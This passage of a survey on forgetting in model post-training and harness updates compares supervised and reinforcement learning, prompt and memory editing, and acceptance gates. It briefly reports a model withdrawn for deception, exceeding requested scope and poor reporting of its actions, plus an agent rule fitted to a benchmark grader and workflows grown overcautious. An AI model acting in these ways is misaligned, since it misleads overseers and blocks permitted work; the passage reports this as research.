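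A developer can measure this divergence during training without keeping old data, so it is a useful warning. It is weaker as a limit on old-task loss because it left more than a quarter of the variation in the language models unexplained. A model could also stay close to its original answers on chemistry questions while losing a skill those questions don't test.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

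Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, including that it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data) and can learn from wrong ones. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a method trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Training that used other models' wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses on-policy data.

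Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), then tested it on the other two, on competition mathematics and on two safety datasets. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a much larger Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points:

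| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

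A negative drop means the other abilities improved slightly. GRPO usually includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement-learning method, which lacks GRPO's comparison of answers within a group, also forgot little but learned less.

Chen, Razin and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting, and matched its usual accuracy, when the current model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data. Training on correct answers generated only once, by the initial model, did not prevent severe forgetting. Generating new answers once per pass takes less compute than generating them at every step, as reinforcement learning does.

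Supervised training on a teacher's answers can cause forgetting even if every answer is right. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple classifier that can word each of its two answers in several ways. Suppose the teacher strongly prefers one wording of "yes" and has no preference among the wordings of "no". Training raises the score of the preferred "yes" on prompts like those in the new task. On some old-task prompts where "no" is right, that score then becomes higher than the score of any wording of "no". Reinforcement learning rewards all correct wordings equally, so it creates no such preference and causes no errors on the old task. The proof assumes that training starts from a perfect classifier with no preferred wording and follows the exact average gradient.

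Models trained with reinforcement learning can still forget. In a simulation, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the model began to lose old behaviour when the new behaviour was far from anything it already did. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, identify another cause, which applies even when the set of training prompts never changes. GRPO learns only from prompts on which some sampled answers score better than others. Once a model solves a prompt every time, that prompt produces no gradient, and nothing protects the solution from later updates.

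To isolate the effect of training order, Shen and colleagues saved successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for supervised training of fresh models. They trained one copy on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. For each test prompt, they measured how far the final score had fallen from the best score reached during training. The average fall was larger with the original order in all six combinations of model and subject. For a Llama model trained on programming, it was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with shuffling. Replaying earlier successes while training in the original order reduced the fall in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points.

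### Disputes over KL divergence

Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had. Across their models, tasks and methods, the correlation was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). The divergences were far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks, so a single line fitted to all the results may understate the relationship within each task.

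Even within a task, higher divergence did not always come with more forgetting. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own initial answers to MMLU, its divergence was 3.0 and its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 14.0 points. Training on the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence of 9.2 but a smaller average drop of 11.9 points.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked inside the network for an explanation of forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions and searched for its circuit, the set of attention heads that most affected its answers. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. To find the circuit, the researchers swapped the heads' activations between altered versions of a question and looked for the smallest set that could change the answer.

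The original model's circuit contained 297 heads, just over half of the model's heads. The reinforcement-learning model's circuit included about 68% of those 297 heads, compared with 52% for the supervised model. In the runs that scored highest on the new task, the overlap after two passes was 72.5% for reinforcement learning and 59.0% for supervised training. The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its earlier abilities, although its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that output distance alone does not fully predict forgetting, and that preserved circuits may help explain the difference.

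This result does not directly refute *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on tests of old abilities. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they compared supervised training alone with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

The evidence about circuits is also limited. Circuits this large overlap considerably by chance, so with randomly chosen heads, the supervised model's circuit would have included about 46% of the original heads, and the reinforcement-learning model's about 51%. The search used chemistry questions, so the circuits it found may not be the ones that support the old abilities. The study covers only one model.

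### A budget for each update

Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, use a measure of forgetting as an acceptance criterion. Their system builds on SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training material. Each piece of material produces a LoRA adapter, and STABLE tests the adapter before merging it into the weights. If f is the measured forgetting and ε the budget, the gate proceeds as follows:

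1. If f ≤ ε, it merges the whole adapter.
2. Otherwise, it multiplies the adapter by a factor α between 0.1 and 1, and searches for the largest α that meets the budget.
3. If no such factor works, it rejects the adapter.

Shrinking an adapter's weight change keeps part of the new learning. Near a minimum of the old-task loss, halving a small change cuts the increase in that loss to about a quarter. Searching for how much to shrink the change takes five evaluations per adapter, which adds compute to every update.

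Hoy and Celik compare three measures of forgetting, all based on questions about earlier updates:

- **Accuracy drop:** the fall in the share of questions that the model answers correctly, as judged by another language model.
- **Increase in bits:** the rise in the average of −log₂ p per token, where p is the probability that each model gives to the tokens of its own answers. A rise of 0.08 bits means that the typical probability has fallen to about 95% of its earlier value.
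- **KL divergence:** the average difference, in bits per token, between the log-probabilities that the new and old models give to the new model's answers.

Only the accuracy test measures whether answers are right, so a model that has become confidently wrong could pass the bits test. The accuracy test is coarse when there are few questions. With 14 or fewer, losing even one correct answer exceeds a 7% budget.

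The researchers tested each gate on Qwen2.5-7B in 12 runs, each with eight updates drawn from a set of factual questions. The first update had no earlier ones to protect, which left 84 decisions per gate. The table gives the average accuracy on questions about all eight updates:

| Measure and budget | Original model | After eight updates | Merged whole | Shrunk | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
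| Accuracy drop, 7% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 43 | 41 | 0 |
| Accuracy drop, 10% | 33.7% | 37.8% | 51 | 33 | 0 |
| Bits, 0.08 | 32.2% | 34.9% | 34 | 50 | 0 |
| Bits, 0.06 | 33.3% | 35.1% | 23 | 59 | 2 |
| KL, 0.7 | 32.6% | 34.5% | 60 | 15 | 9 |
| KL, 0.5 | 32.0% | 29.5% | 42 | 25 | 17 |

Hoy and Celik report these gains as sums over the eight updates. The best totals were +0.397 for the accuracy gate, +0.216 for the bits gate and +0.154 for the KL gate, or averages of 5.0, 2.7 and 1.9 points per update. With the stricter KL budget, the model ended 2.5 points below the original.

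The ranking of the gates is uncertain. The standard error for a single update was usually between five and ten points, and even the original model's average varied from 32.0% to 33.7% between evaluations. The tables compare each gate with the original model rather than with a system that merged every adapter in full, so they do not show how much forgetting the gates prevented.

The total change also exceeded the gate's limit for a single merge. That limit was a KL divergence of 0.7 bits per token, and the final model's divergence from the original averaged 1.56.

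## Forgetting when only prompts, memories and skills change

Penalties, replay and budgets limit what training does to a model's weights. When a system learns only by editing text, the model doesn't need these protections because its weights never change. But users deal with the model and its harness together, and an edit to the harness can make the whole system worse at something it did well before.

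### What stays the same when the weights are frozen

When a user sends a request x, the harness selects some of its stored text and places it in the model's context. The probability of an answer y is then

p_θ(y | r(s, x), x)

where s is everything the harness stores and r(s, x) is the part it selects for this request. In the notation of *Continual Learning Exam*, a text update is a step from (θ, sₙ) to (θ, sₙ₊₁). Given the same context, the model assigns the same probabilities before and after that step. In this sense, frozen weights cannot forget.

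The context for an old request can change, however, because the harness now selects from sₙ₊₁ for every request. If R_old is the score on an old task, the update changes it by

R_old(θ, sₙ₊₁) − R_old(θ, sₙ)

and this difference can be negative. Adding text is enough to cause a large drop. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, gave frozen models skill documents written for particular benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored 50.0% on OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, with no skill document. With one that GPT-5.5 had written in a single attempt, it scored 20.4%. A document by a human expert lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on simulated household tasks from 73.1% to 56.7%.

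Restoring the old text brings back the old behaviour, apart from the randomness of sampling. Recovery is harder after a weight update. Zheng and colleagues had to train their model on half of the old questions before it could answer the other half. But some information exists only in the text, such as a customer's delivery address in an agent's notes, and it is lost if an update deletes it and nobody has kept a copy.

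### How an edit affects old tasks

The simplest cause of forgetting is overwriting. Suppose a prompt tells the model to put its final number in a box, and an optimiser working on multiple-choice questions replaces this with an instruction to give a single letter. The prompt no longer contains an instruction that the earlier numerical task depended on.

A new rule can also make an agent worse at some tasks even when every old rule stays in place. *RIZZ* (2026) divides an agent's advice among several documents because a rule that helps with one family of tasks can harm another. For example, Yang and colleagues' system learned a spreadsheet rule that tells the agent to write calculated values into the cells, even when the request mentions formulas, because the benchmark's grader reads the values. That rule would spoil a budget that is supposed to recalculate when its owner changes a figure.

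Sensible rules can become harmful as they accumulate. In a study of agents that rewrite their own workflows, Yu and colleagues found that the optimiser kept adding validation steps after failures on difficult tasks. Each step was a reasonable response to a particular failure, but together they made the workflow overcautious, so it sometimes rejected valid but slightly unusual actions or ended a task it could still have completed.

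An agent may also stop reading a useful entry that is still in its memory. Suppose it retrieves the five skills most similar to each request, and an old skill for calculating a polygon's area ranks fourth. If the agent stores three new skills that rank higher, the old one falls to seventh and no longer reaches the model. In Yu and colleagues' skill experiment, the store held at most 30 skills and deleted the least used when it was full, so a skill the agent no longer retrieved would eventually be deleted.

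### Context collapse and itemised playbooks

A model that rewrites its notes can drop the details that made them useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded an extreme case on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications such as email. Their agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites the whole memory at each step. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. One step later the memory held 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% for an agent with no memory.

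Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. The rewrite removed more than 99% of the text. Losing everything useful would explain a fall to 63.7%, but the agent's score fell 6.6 points below that, so either the remaining text misled the agent or the scores are noisy. This single case study shows that collapse can happen, but not how often.

One remedy, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), stores advice as a playbook of separate entries. One component attempts the tasks, a second extracts lessons from the results, and a third turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook, so no model rewrites the whole document. Each entry has an identifier and two counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. ACE also finds and removes near-duplicate entries by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

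With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while the prompt optimiser GEPA reached 46.4%. ACE needed 357 trial runs and GEPA needed 1,434. ACE uses fewer runs partly because it skips the loop in which GEPA tests new prompts, so it lacks that check for harmful changes. These scores measure how well the agent learned one benchmark, not whether it kept other abilities.

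ACE can lower performance even on the task it is learning. Zhang and colleagues tested it on FiNER, in which a model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 types. The model alone scored 70.7%. When ACE updated its playbook after each question without seeing the correct answers, the score fell to 67.3%. With the correct answers, it rose to 76.7%. But on a second financial task, ACE improved the score by 11 points even without the correct answers.

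### One prompt for three subjects

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gives the clearest example of forgetting when only text changes. In its experiment on tool use, finance and biology, GEPA's prompt gained almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage.

Each stage began with the prompt from the previous stage and used 500 examples from the current subject, but none from earlier subjects. The researchers kept the version of the prompt that performed best on the current subject. They could therefore keep a rewrite that improved the biology score no matter how much it lowered the financial score.

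The subjects also required different answer formats: a financial answer had to be in a box and a biology answer in a pair of tags. A correct answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of GEPA's loss may come from formatting errors. The reported scores do not separate these from worse reasoning about finance. Formatting errors would still break a program that expects a boxed number, but a developer might fix them with one sentence in the prompt, while worse reasoning would be harder to fix.

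The financial test had 128 questions, so each score has a standard error of at most about four percentage points. If "almost 40%" means percentage points, the fall is far larger than that error. The experiment covers only one small model, and larger models may perform better with a prompt full of instructions for other tasks.

ACE did only slightly better than GEPA. Its score on the financial questions also rose and then fell when the biology task began, although its playbook consisted of separate entries. SDFT, which trains the weights, was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. In this experiment, SDFT therefore showed less forgetting than ACE and GEPA, which left the weights frozen.

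Text updates can work well when tasks resemble each other. The same researchers tested ACE on linked tasks in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Qwen-32B completed 46.5% of the three-step sequences with a playbook, up from 32.4% without one, and it improved on sequences of one, five and ten steps too. In this test, ACE could only add entries to the playbook, and all the tasks used similar procedures. The researchers did not check whether the playbook made the model worse at tasks outside Gmail.

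### Changes to workflows, skills and memories

Yu and colleagues looked for forgetting in an agent's workflow, skills, memory and weights. For each part, they compared ordinary updating with their Capability-Preserving Evolution (CPE), a version designed to protect old abilities.

The workflow experiment used simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. GPT-5 nano first sorted the tasks into simple and complex ones. The researchers built a starting workflow on the simple tasks, and an optimiser then revised it for up to three rounds using a fifth of the complex ones. Under CPE, the optimiser also received behavioural anchors, which are short descriptions of the starting workflow's aims, its rules for output and the mistakes it avoided. The researchers then tested the revised workflows on all 68 simple tasks and on the remaining complex ones. The table gives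 average success rates across the three businesses:

| Model | Simple tasks, ordinary updating | Simple tasks, with anchors | Complex tasks, ordinary updating | Complex tasks, with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 52.8% | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.8% | 55.7% | 22.8% | 26.7% |

Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that ordinary updating damaged old abilities, but their results table omits the starting workflow's score. The 11-point difference for GPT-5.1 is between two revised workflows, so ordinary updating may have lowered the score on simple tasks by more than 11 points, by less, or not at all.

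The difference is also uncertain. GPT-5.1 completed 27 of the 68 simple tasks after ordinary updating and 35 with anchors. Each workflow was evaluated once, so this eight-task difference has a standard error of about six tasks if the two results are treated as independent. Anchors also improved performance on the complex tasks, so they may have produced better workflows in general rather than specifically protecting old abilities.

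The memory experiment does include a score from before the update. Agents using GPT-4o mini or GPT-5 nano first built up notes on three areas of school mathematics, then updated them while solving geometry problems. Average accuracy on the first three areas fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. When the system protected notes that had repeatedly contributed to successful answers, accuracy was 83.3%. The loss without protection occurred even though the model weights were frozen, but it was small (about 28 of 1,200 answers) and was measured with only one random seed.

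In the skill experiment, the agents learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory. Yu and colleagues report that algebra scores declined as ordinary updating continued. At the end, CPE was ahead by 1.6 to 1.8 points on algebra, 0.3 to 0.4 on geometry and 2.4 to 2.6 on number theory. Its lead was largest on number theory, but the agents learned that last, so no later subject could have damaged the skill. Much of CPE's benefit may therefore have come from better learning rather than less forgetting.

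CPE's version for weights applies elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to a LoRA adapter. After three stages of medical training, this version scored 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than ordinary updating.

### Harnesses fitted to recent cases

A text update can cause regressions on tasks the system never trained on. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four published methods for improving harnesses, all from the same starting harness and with Claude Opus 4.8 frozen. For office work, the methods learned from 120 legal tasks, and the researchers tested the resulting harnesses on three other benchmarks of professional work. All four methods improved on the legal tasks, but several ended below the starting harness on the other benchmarks.

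Including the starting harness allows a before-and-after comparison, which the workflow table does not. Xia and colleagues attribute the losses partly to edits that exploit patterns in one benchmark and partly to added complexity that doesn't help on other tasks. For example, an instruction to look for a certain clause in every document could help with contracts but waste time on a sales report.

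*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found a similar problem with material that changes over time. The methods had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days, and they learned from the reports one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. GEPA mostly added general advice about financial analysis, and its accuracy on future years declined. ACE fitted past years better but also failed on future ones. This evidence is weaker because the untrained model was right only about half the time and each year's test had only 50 reports.

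### Undoing a text update

Text takes little storage. The memory that collapsed in the AppWorld case held 18,282 tokens, which would fit in a file well under a megabyte. A developer could save a copy at every step and restore the one from step 60 after noticing the drop. Yang and colleagues' system also records which edits it applied at each step, so a developer can trace any line of the skill document to its source.

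Restoring a whole document also removes everything useful the agent has learned since. Undoing only the harmful part would be better, but *GraphSkillAA* (2026) argues that most methods make this difficult because they optimise text or complete candidates as a whole. Keeping entries separate helps, although later entries may depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent learns to store dates with the day before the month, and later adds a rule for converting them to the American order. If a developer removes only the first rule, the agent may start swapping days and months in dates that were already correct.

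### Why elastic weight consolidation does not carry over

It would be useful to have EWC's protection for a prompt, with a high price on changing the sentences that old tasks need. But the penalty

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

depends on four properties of weights that text does not reliably have.

The Fisher value Fᵢ requires derivatives because it describes the effect of a tiny change in weight i. *SkillProx* (2026), a method for editing skill files, states that textual skills are discrete and non-differentiable. An editor can replace "always" with "never" but cannot move a hundredth of the way from one to the other. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a developer with access to the weights can calculate derivatives with respect to those numbers. But a small change to them usually gives a list that matches no token, so the derivative describes a change that no editor can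 make. Some prompt optimisers use "textual gradients", which are written criticisms of the current prompt. These can suggest an improvement, but they don't measure how fast performance on old tasks would fall.

The penalty also needs fixed coordinates, so that θᵢ and θ*ᵢ are two values of the same weight, but words in a prompt have no fixed positions. If someone inserts a sentence at the top, the words at almost every position will differ, even though all the old instructions are intact. A paraphrase can also replace most of the words and leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged.

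Even with permanent names for each sentence or entry, a developer would need an importance value for each one. The developer could measure it by deleting one entry at a time and rerunning the old tests. For 30 skills and 200 questions, this takes 6,000 answers, plus 200 with all the skills in place. The results can be misleading if two skills state the same rule, because deleting either one has no effect and both appear unimportant, but deleting both removes the rule. EWC has a similar weakness when it ignores how weights interact. With text, every new entry can also change the importance of the others, so the developer would have to repeat the measurements after each update.

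The last requirement is that small changes have small effects, at least near the starting point. Edits to text can fail this requirement. Deleting "not" from "Do not issue refunds without approval" removes one word and reverses the instruction. Yang and colleagues report a large gain from little text. On LiveMathematicianBench, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, GPT-5.5 scored 37.6% with no skill document and 66.9% with the final one. The system had accepted only one update, and the document had grown from 154 to 379 tokens. Some of the gain may have come from the original 154 tokens, because the comparison is with no document. Large changes can also have no effect. For example, an agent could add thousands of tokens to a memory that the harness never retrieves, and its answers would stay the same.

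Yu and colleagues offer a proof that a preservation penalty limits forgetting, and they state it for workflows, skills and memories as well as weights. If g is the gradient of the new loss, and the matrix M sets how strongly the penalty resists movement in each direction, then for a small update

rise in old loss ≤ (c/2λ²)·gᵀM⁻¹g + smaller terms

The constant c must be large enough that cM is at least as great as the old loss's curvature in every direction. Under these conditions, doubling λ cuts the main term to a quarter. The proof also assumes that the old loss is twice differentiable and that the update starts at a local minimum. A trained adapter may roughly meet these assumptions, but a list of sentences has no gradient or curvature, so the result gives no guarantee for Yu and colleagues' text experiments.

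### Substitutes for the penalty

A prompt can have gradients if it is a set of trained numbers, which the model reads before the user's request as if they were its internal values for earlier text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested one such method, Cartridges, which keeps the model frozen and trains a prefix equivalent to 2,048 tokens. Because the numbers have fixed positions and derivatives, a developer could calculate Fisher values and add EWC's penalty. But the numbers are trained parameters, much like a LoRA adapter. People cannot read them, and training them requires access to the model's internal calculations. Being able to use EWC on such a prefix therefore does not make it usable on written prompts and memories.

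The experiment did not test that combination. It trained a fresh prefix at each stage on material from all the stages so far. The results were less sensitive to a change of subject than GEPA's, but did not improve steadily across the three subjects.

Other substitutes keep the text and limit how it changes. Yang and colleagues' system, SkillOpt, collects suggested additions, deletions and replacements, ranks them by expected usefulness, and applies only the best few at each step. The default limit starts at four edits and falls to two. The researchers compare this limit to a learning rate. They varied it with GPT-5.5 on SearchQA (general questions), SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench:

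| Maximum edits per step | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMathematicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 77.5% | 62.1% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 77.5% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 78.2% | 56.5% |
| 4, from a separate comparison | 87.1% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| 8 | 87.0% | 73.6% | 66.9% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| No limit | 84.6% | 75.7% | 57.3% |

Scores show no consistent trend between limits of 1 and 16. In a separate comparison, removing the limit lowered all three scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points. But a limit of four, in what appears to be the same setting, scored 56.5% in one comparison and 61.3% in the other, so scores can differ this much even when the limit doesn't change.

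The table also measures only each document's performance on the task it was written for. Yang and colleagues tested finished documents with other models and harnesses, and on a related mathematics benchmark, and scores improved in every case. Those experiments do not test whether a document written for spreadsheet tasks makes the same agent worse at unrelated work.

Xia and colleagues use a similar limit, which tightens over T rounds:

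b_t = b_min + (b_max − b_min)·½(1 + cos(πt/T))

With a maximum of eight edits and a minimum of two, for example, the limit would fall from eight at the start to five halfway through and two at the end. Fewer edits make it easier to tell which one caused a change in the score. Xia and colleagues describe the link to mathematical penalties as an analogy. Their harness beat the starting one on all six test sets it had not learned from, but their method also rejected edits tailored to one benchmark and removed components that had stopped helping, so this result does not isolate the effect of the edit limit.

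ACE's identifiers solve part of the coordinate problem, because a developer can check that entry 12 is the same before and after an update. Its counters are a rough substitute for importance values, but they count how often the agent judged an entry helpful, so a rule for preparing annual accounts may score low for eleven months and then be essential. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an education system built on ACE, also points out that the basic method does not specify which entries the model sees as the playbook grows. *RIZZ* addresses this by keeping separate playbooks for different kinds of task, plus a shared one that accepts a rule only if evidence from several kinds of task supports it. This can prevent rules from interfering with each other, provided the system sends each request to the right playbook.

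SkillOpt protects one section of its skill document from ordinary edits. The section holds lessons from comparing the same tasks under successive versions, including tasks that got worse. Only a slower update, run once per pass through the training data, can change it. Removing both this section and the system's advice to its own optimiser lowered the SpreadsheetBench score from 77.5% to 55.0%, while the other two scores fell by less than two points. Remembering what worked can therefore matter a great deal for learning one kind of task, but the experiment did not test unrelated tasks.

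Behavioural anchors come closest to EWC's purpose, because they describe what the agent should continue to do. But the optimiser receives them only as more text, so it can fail to follow an anchor, or follow all of them and still break a behaviour that none of them covers. The workflow experiment is evidence that anchors improve revisions, but it does not establish a limit on how much an old score can fall.

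A developer can guarantee limits on changes to the text itself. Ordinary code can compare two versions and refuse any update that alters a protected line or changes more than four entries. These checks keep reviews short and make mistakes easier to undo. They do not limit the loss on old tasks, because the harness may stop retrieving a protected line or the model may follow a newer one that contradicts it. The developer has to rerun the old tasks with the new text to measure that loss.

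## Acceptance criteria and how permitted losses add up

An acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding whether a model's loss on old tasks is acceptable. It is set before the developer reruns those tasks and measures the loss.

### The parts of an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion can limit losses in the average score, in the score for each category of task, or on each test item. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly both before and after an update, but the update fixes ten wrong answers and breaks ten correct ones. The category score stays the same, so only a check on each item would detect the ten losses. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, cite measurements of gates that accept any edit that raises the average score. The accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 43% of the items that the incumbent had solved.

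The other parts give the name TAME its letters. The tolerance η is the largest measured loss that the criterion allows. The anchor is the score level against which it measures that loss. The margin τ is the smallest measured gain that it demands, and the evaluation data are the test items that produce the scores. Hamm and Zhang accept a candidate only if it passes two checks:

average score of candidate − average score of incumbent ≥ τ

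score of candidate in category c ≥ anchor for category c − η, for every c

For example, if a category has an anchor of 0.90 and a tolerance of 0.05, a candidate must score at least 0.85 in that category. A greedy gate has a margin of zero and no second check, so it does not limit the loss in any category.

Many published rules fit this scheme with different settings. Self-Harness, a system in which an agent edits its own harness, accepts an edit only if the total improves on at least one of two task sets and declines on neither. Its tolerance is zero on each total, although individual tasks can still get worse. STEVE, a prompt optimiser, works more like a penalty. It accepts a prompt if the gain on four hard cases exceeds a multiple of the loss on 20 examples that the original prompt had solved. A large enough gain can therefore offset any loss, as it can with elastic weight consolidation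 (EWC).

### Absolute floors and relative limits

A developer can also replace the anchor and tolerance with an absolute floor, such as a rule that every release must refuse at least 95% of a set of harmful requests. The floor stays the same however many updates follow. But a floor of 0.80 allows a system that scores 0.95 to lose 0.15 in a single update. It also rejects an update that improves a system from 0.70 to 0.78.

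OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates both kinds of standard. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. The word "bar" suggests an absolute floor, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also compared the model with its predecessor. She said it did worse in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

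OpenAI had described the Astra model as state of the art in software engineering, science and several other areas. A criterion that averaged its scores in these areas with its alignment scores might have accepted it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) supports the decision to scrap the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision.

### Ten small losses

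Relative limits have a weakness that appears even when every score is exact. Suppose a system has two categories of task, and the gate compares each candidate with the incumbent, using a tolerance of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01. A proposer submits ten edits in a row. Each one lowers the first category by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.07, so the average rises by 0.01 and the gate accepts:

| Accepted edits | Category 1 | Category 2 | Average |
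|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The first category has lost 0.50, ten times the tolerance, although no single edit broke the rule. The anchor moved down with every accepted edit, so each new candidate had a lower score to match.

Hamm and Zhang prove that this can happen with two categories whenever the number of edits k satisfies k(η + 2τ) ≤ 1. With the settings above, a system that starts at 1 in one category and 0 in the other could accept 14 such edits and lose 0.70.

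The margin τ limits the total loss only indirectly. Each accepted edit raises the average by at least τ, and the average cannot exceed 1, so a system that starts at 0.55 can accept at most 0.45/τ edits. A margin of 0.01 allows up to 45 edits, enough to take a category's score from 1 to 0. With a margin of 0.05, each edit in the example would have to raise the second category by 0.15. Only five such edits could pass, and the first category would lose 0.25. But the gate would also reject any harmless update that improved the average by less than 0.05.

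### Start and record anchors

With the start anchor, the gate compares every candidate's scores with those of the first version, so in the example the first category's score can never fall below 0.85. The gate accepts the first edit and rejects the second, which would lower the score to 0.80.

The record anchor instead uses the best score each category has reached so far, counting only the starting version and the candidates the gate has accepted. These records can come from different versions, so a system may have to stay close to a set of scores that no single version ever had.

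Start and record anchors differ once a category has improved. Hamm and Zhang illustrate this with exact scores, a tolerance of 0.02 and a margin of 0.005. Six edits first raise category 1 from 0.50 to 0.80 while category 2 stays at 0.10. The proposer then submits up to 25 more edits, each of which lowers category 1 by 0.019 and raises category 2 by 0.035:

| Anchor | Later edits accepted | Category 1 | Category 2 | Average |
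|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 | 0.325 | 0.975 | 0.650 |
| Start | 16 | 0.496 | 0.660 | 0.578 |
| Record | 1 | 0.781 | 0.135 | 0.458 |

The start anchor allows category 1 to lose nearly all of its gain, because 0.496 is still within 0.02 of the original 0.50. The record anchor preserves the gain but blocks most of the improvement in category 2. Which result is better depends on whether the system's users can do without the gain in category 1.

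### Why a fixed anchor limits the loss

Real scores contain errors. Suppose that every measured score is within ε of the true score. With the start anchor, the limit on the loss in any category follows in three steps:

1. The measured score of the first version is at least its true score minus ε.
2. The gate accepts a later version only if its measured score is at least the measured score of the first version minus η.
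3. The true score of the later version is at least its measured score minus ε.

Together, these give

true score of later version ≥ true score of first version − η − 2ε

With a tolerance of 0.05 and errors of up to 0.03, no accepted version can be more than 0.11 below the first version. This limit does not depend on the number of earlier updates, because the gate compares each version directly with the first one. If the gate rejects a candidate, the current version, which already satisfies the limit, stays in use.

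The same steps give a stronger result for the record anchor. The record is at least as high as the measured score of every earlier accepted version, so the current version's true score can be at most η + 2ε below that of any of them.

The true loss can be as large as the limit, which is the tolerance plus twice the maximum measurement error ε. In Hamm and Zhang's example, the tolerance is 0.02 and ε is 0.05. The first version has a true score of 0.80 but a measured score of 0.75, while a candidate has a true score of 0.68 but a measured score of 0.73. The candidate passes because its measured loss is exactly 0.02, although its true loss is 0.12. If each candidate is compared with the incumbent, errors like these can recur at every update. Even with a tolerance of zero, a category can lose almost 2ε each time in the worst case.

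Unlike the mathematical argument for EWC, this proof uses no gradients or curvature and assumes nothing about how the proposer works. The limit therefore applies to text updates as well as weight updates, and to every version that goes into use, including those soon replaced. It covers only the categories the developer tests, and it requires test items that can keep ε small over the whole run.

### Simulated runs

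Hamm and Zhang compared the anchors in three simulated problems. Each problem had six categories, whose true scores started between 0.20 and 0.60. In one problem the system was a collection of skills, in another a list of up to 40 rules, and in the third a point that moved in small steps through a continuous space. A proposer made one random edit at a time for 300 decisions, with a tolerance of 0.05. They also varied how often an edit that helped one category hurt another. They counted a category as lost if its true score ever fell more than 0.2 below its starting value.

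The figures below show the share of runs that lost a category when categories conflicted strongly and each had 100 test items. The ranges show how the share varied across problems.

| Gate | Runs that lost a category |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 40–98% |
| Margin on the average, no category check | 25–82% |
| Category check against the incumbent | 20–58% |
| Category check against the start | At most 1% |
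| Category check against the records | At most 1% |

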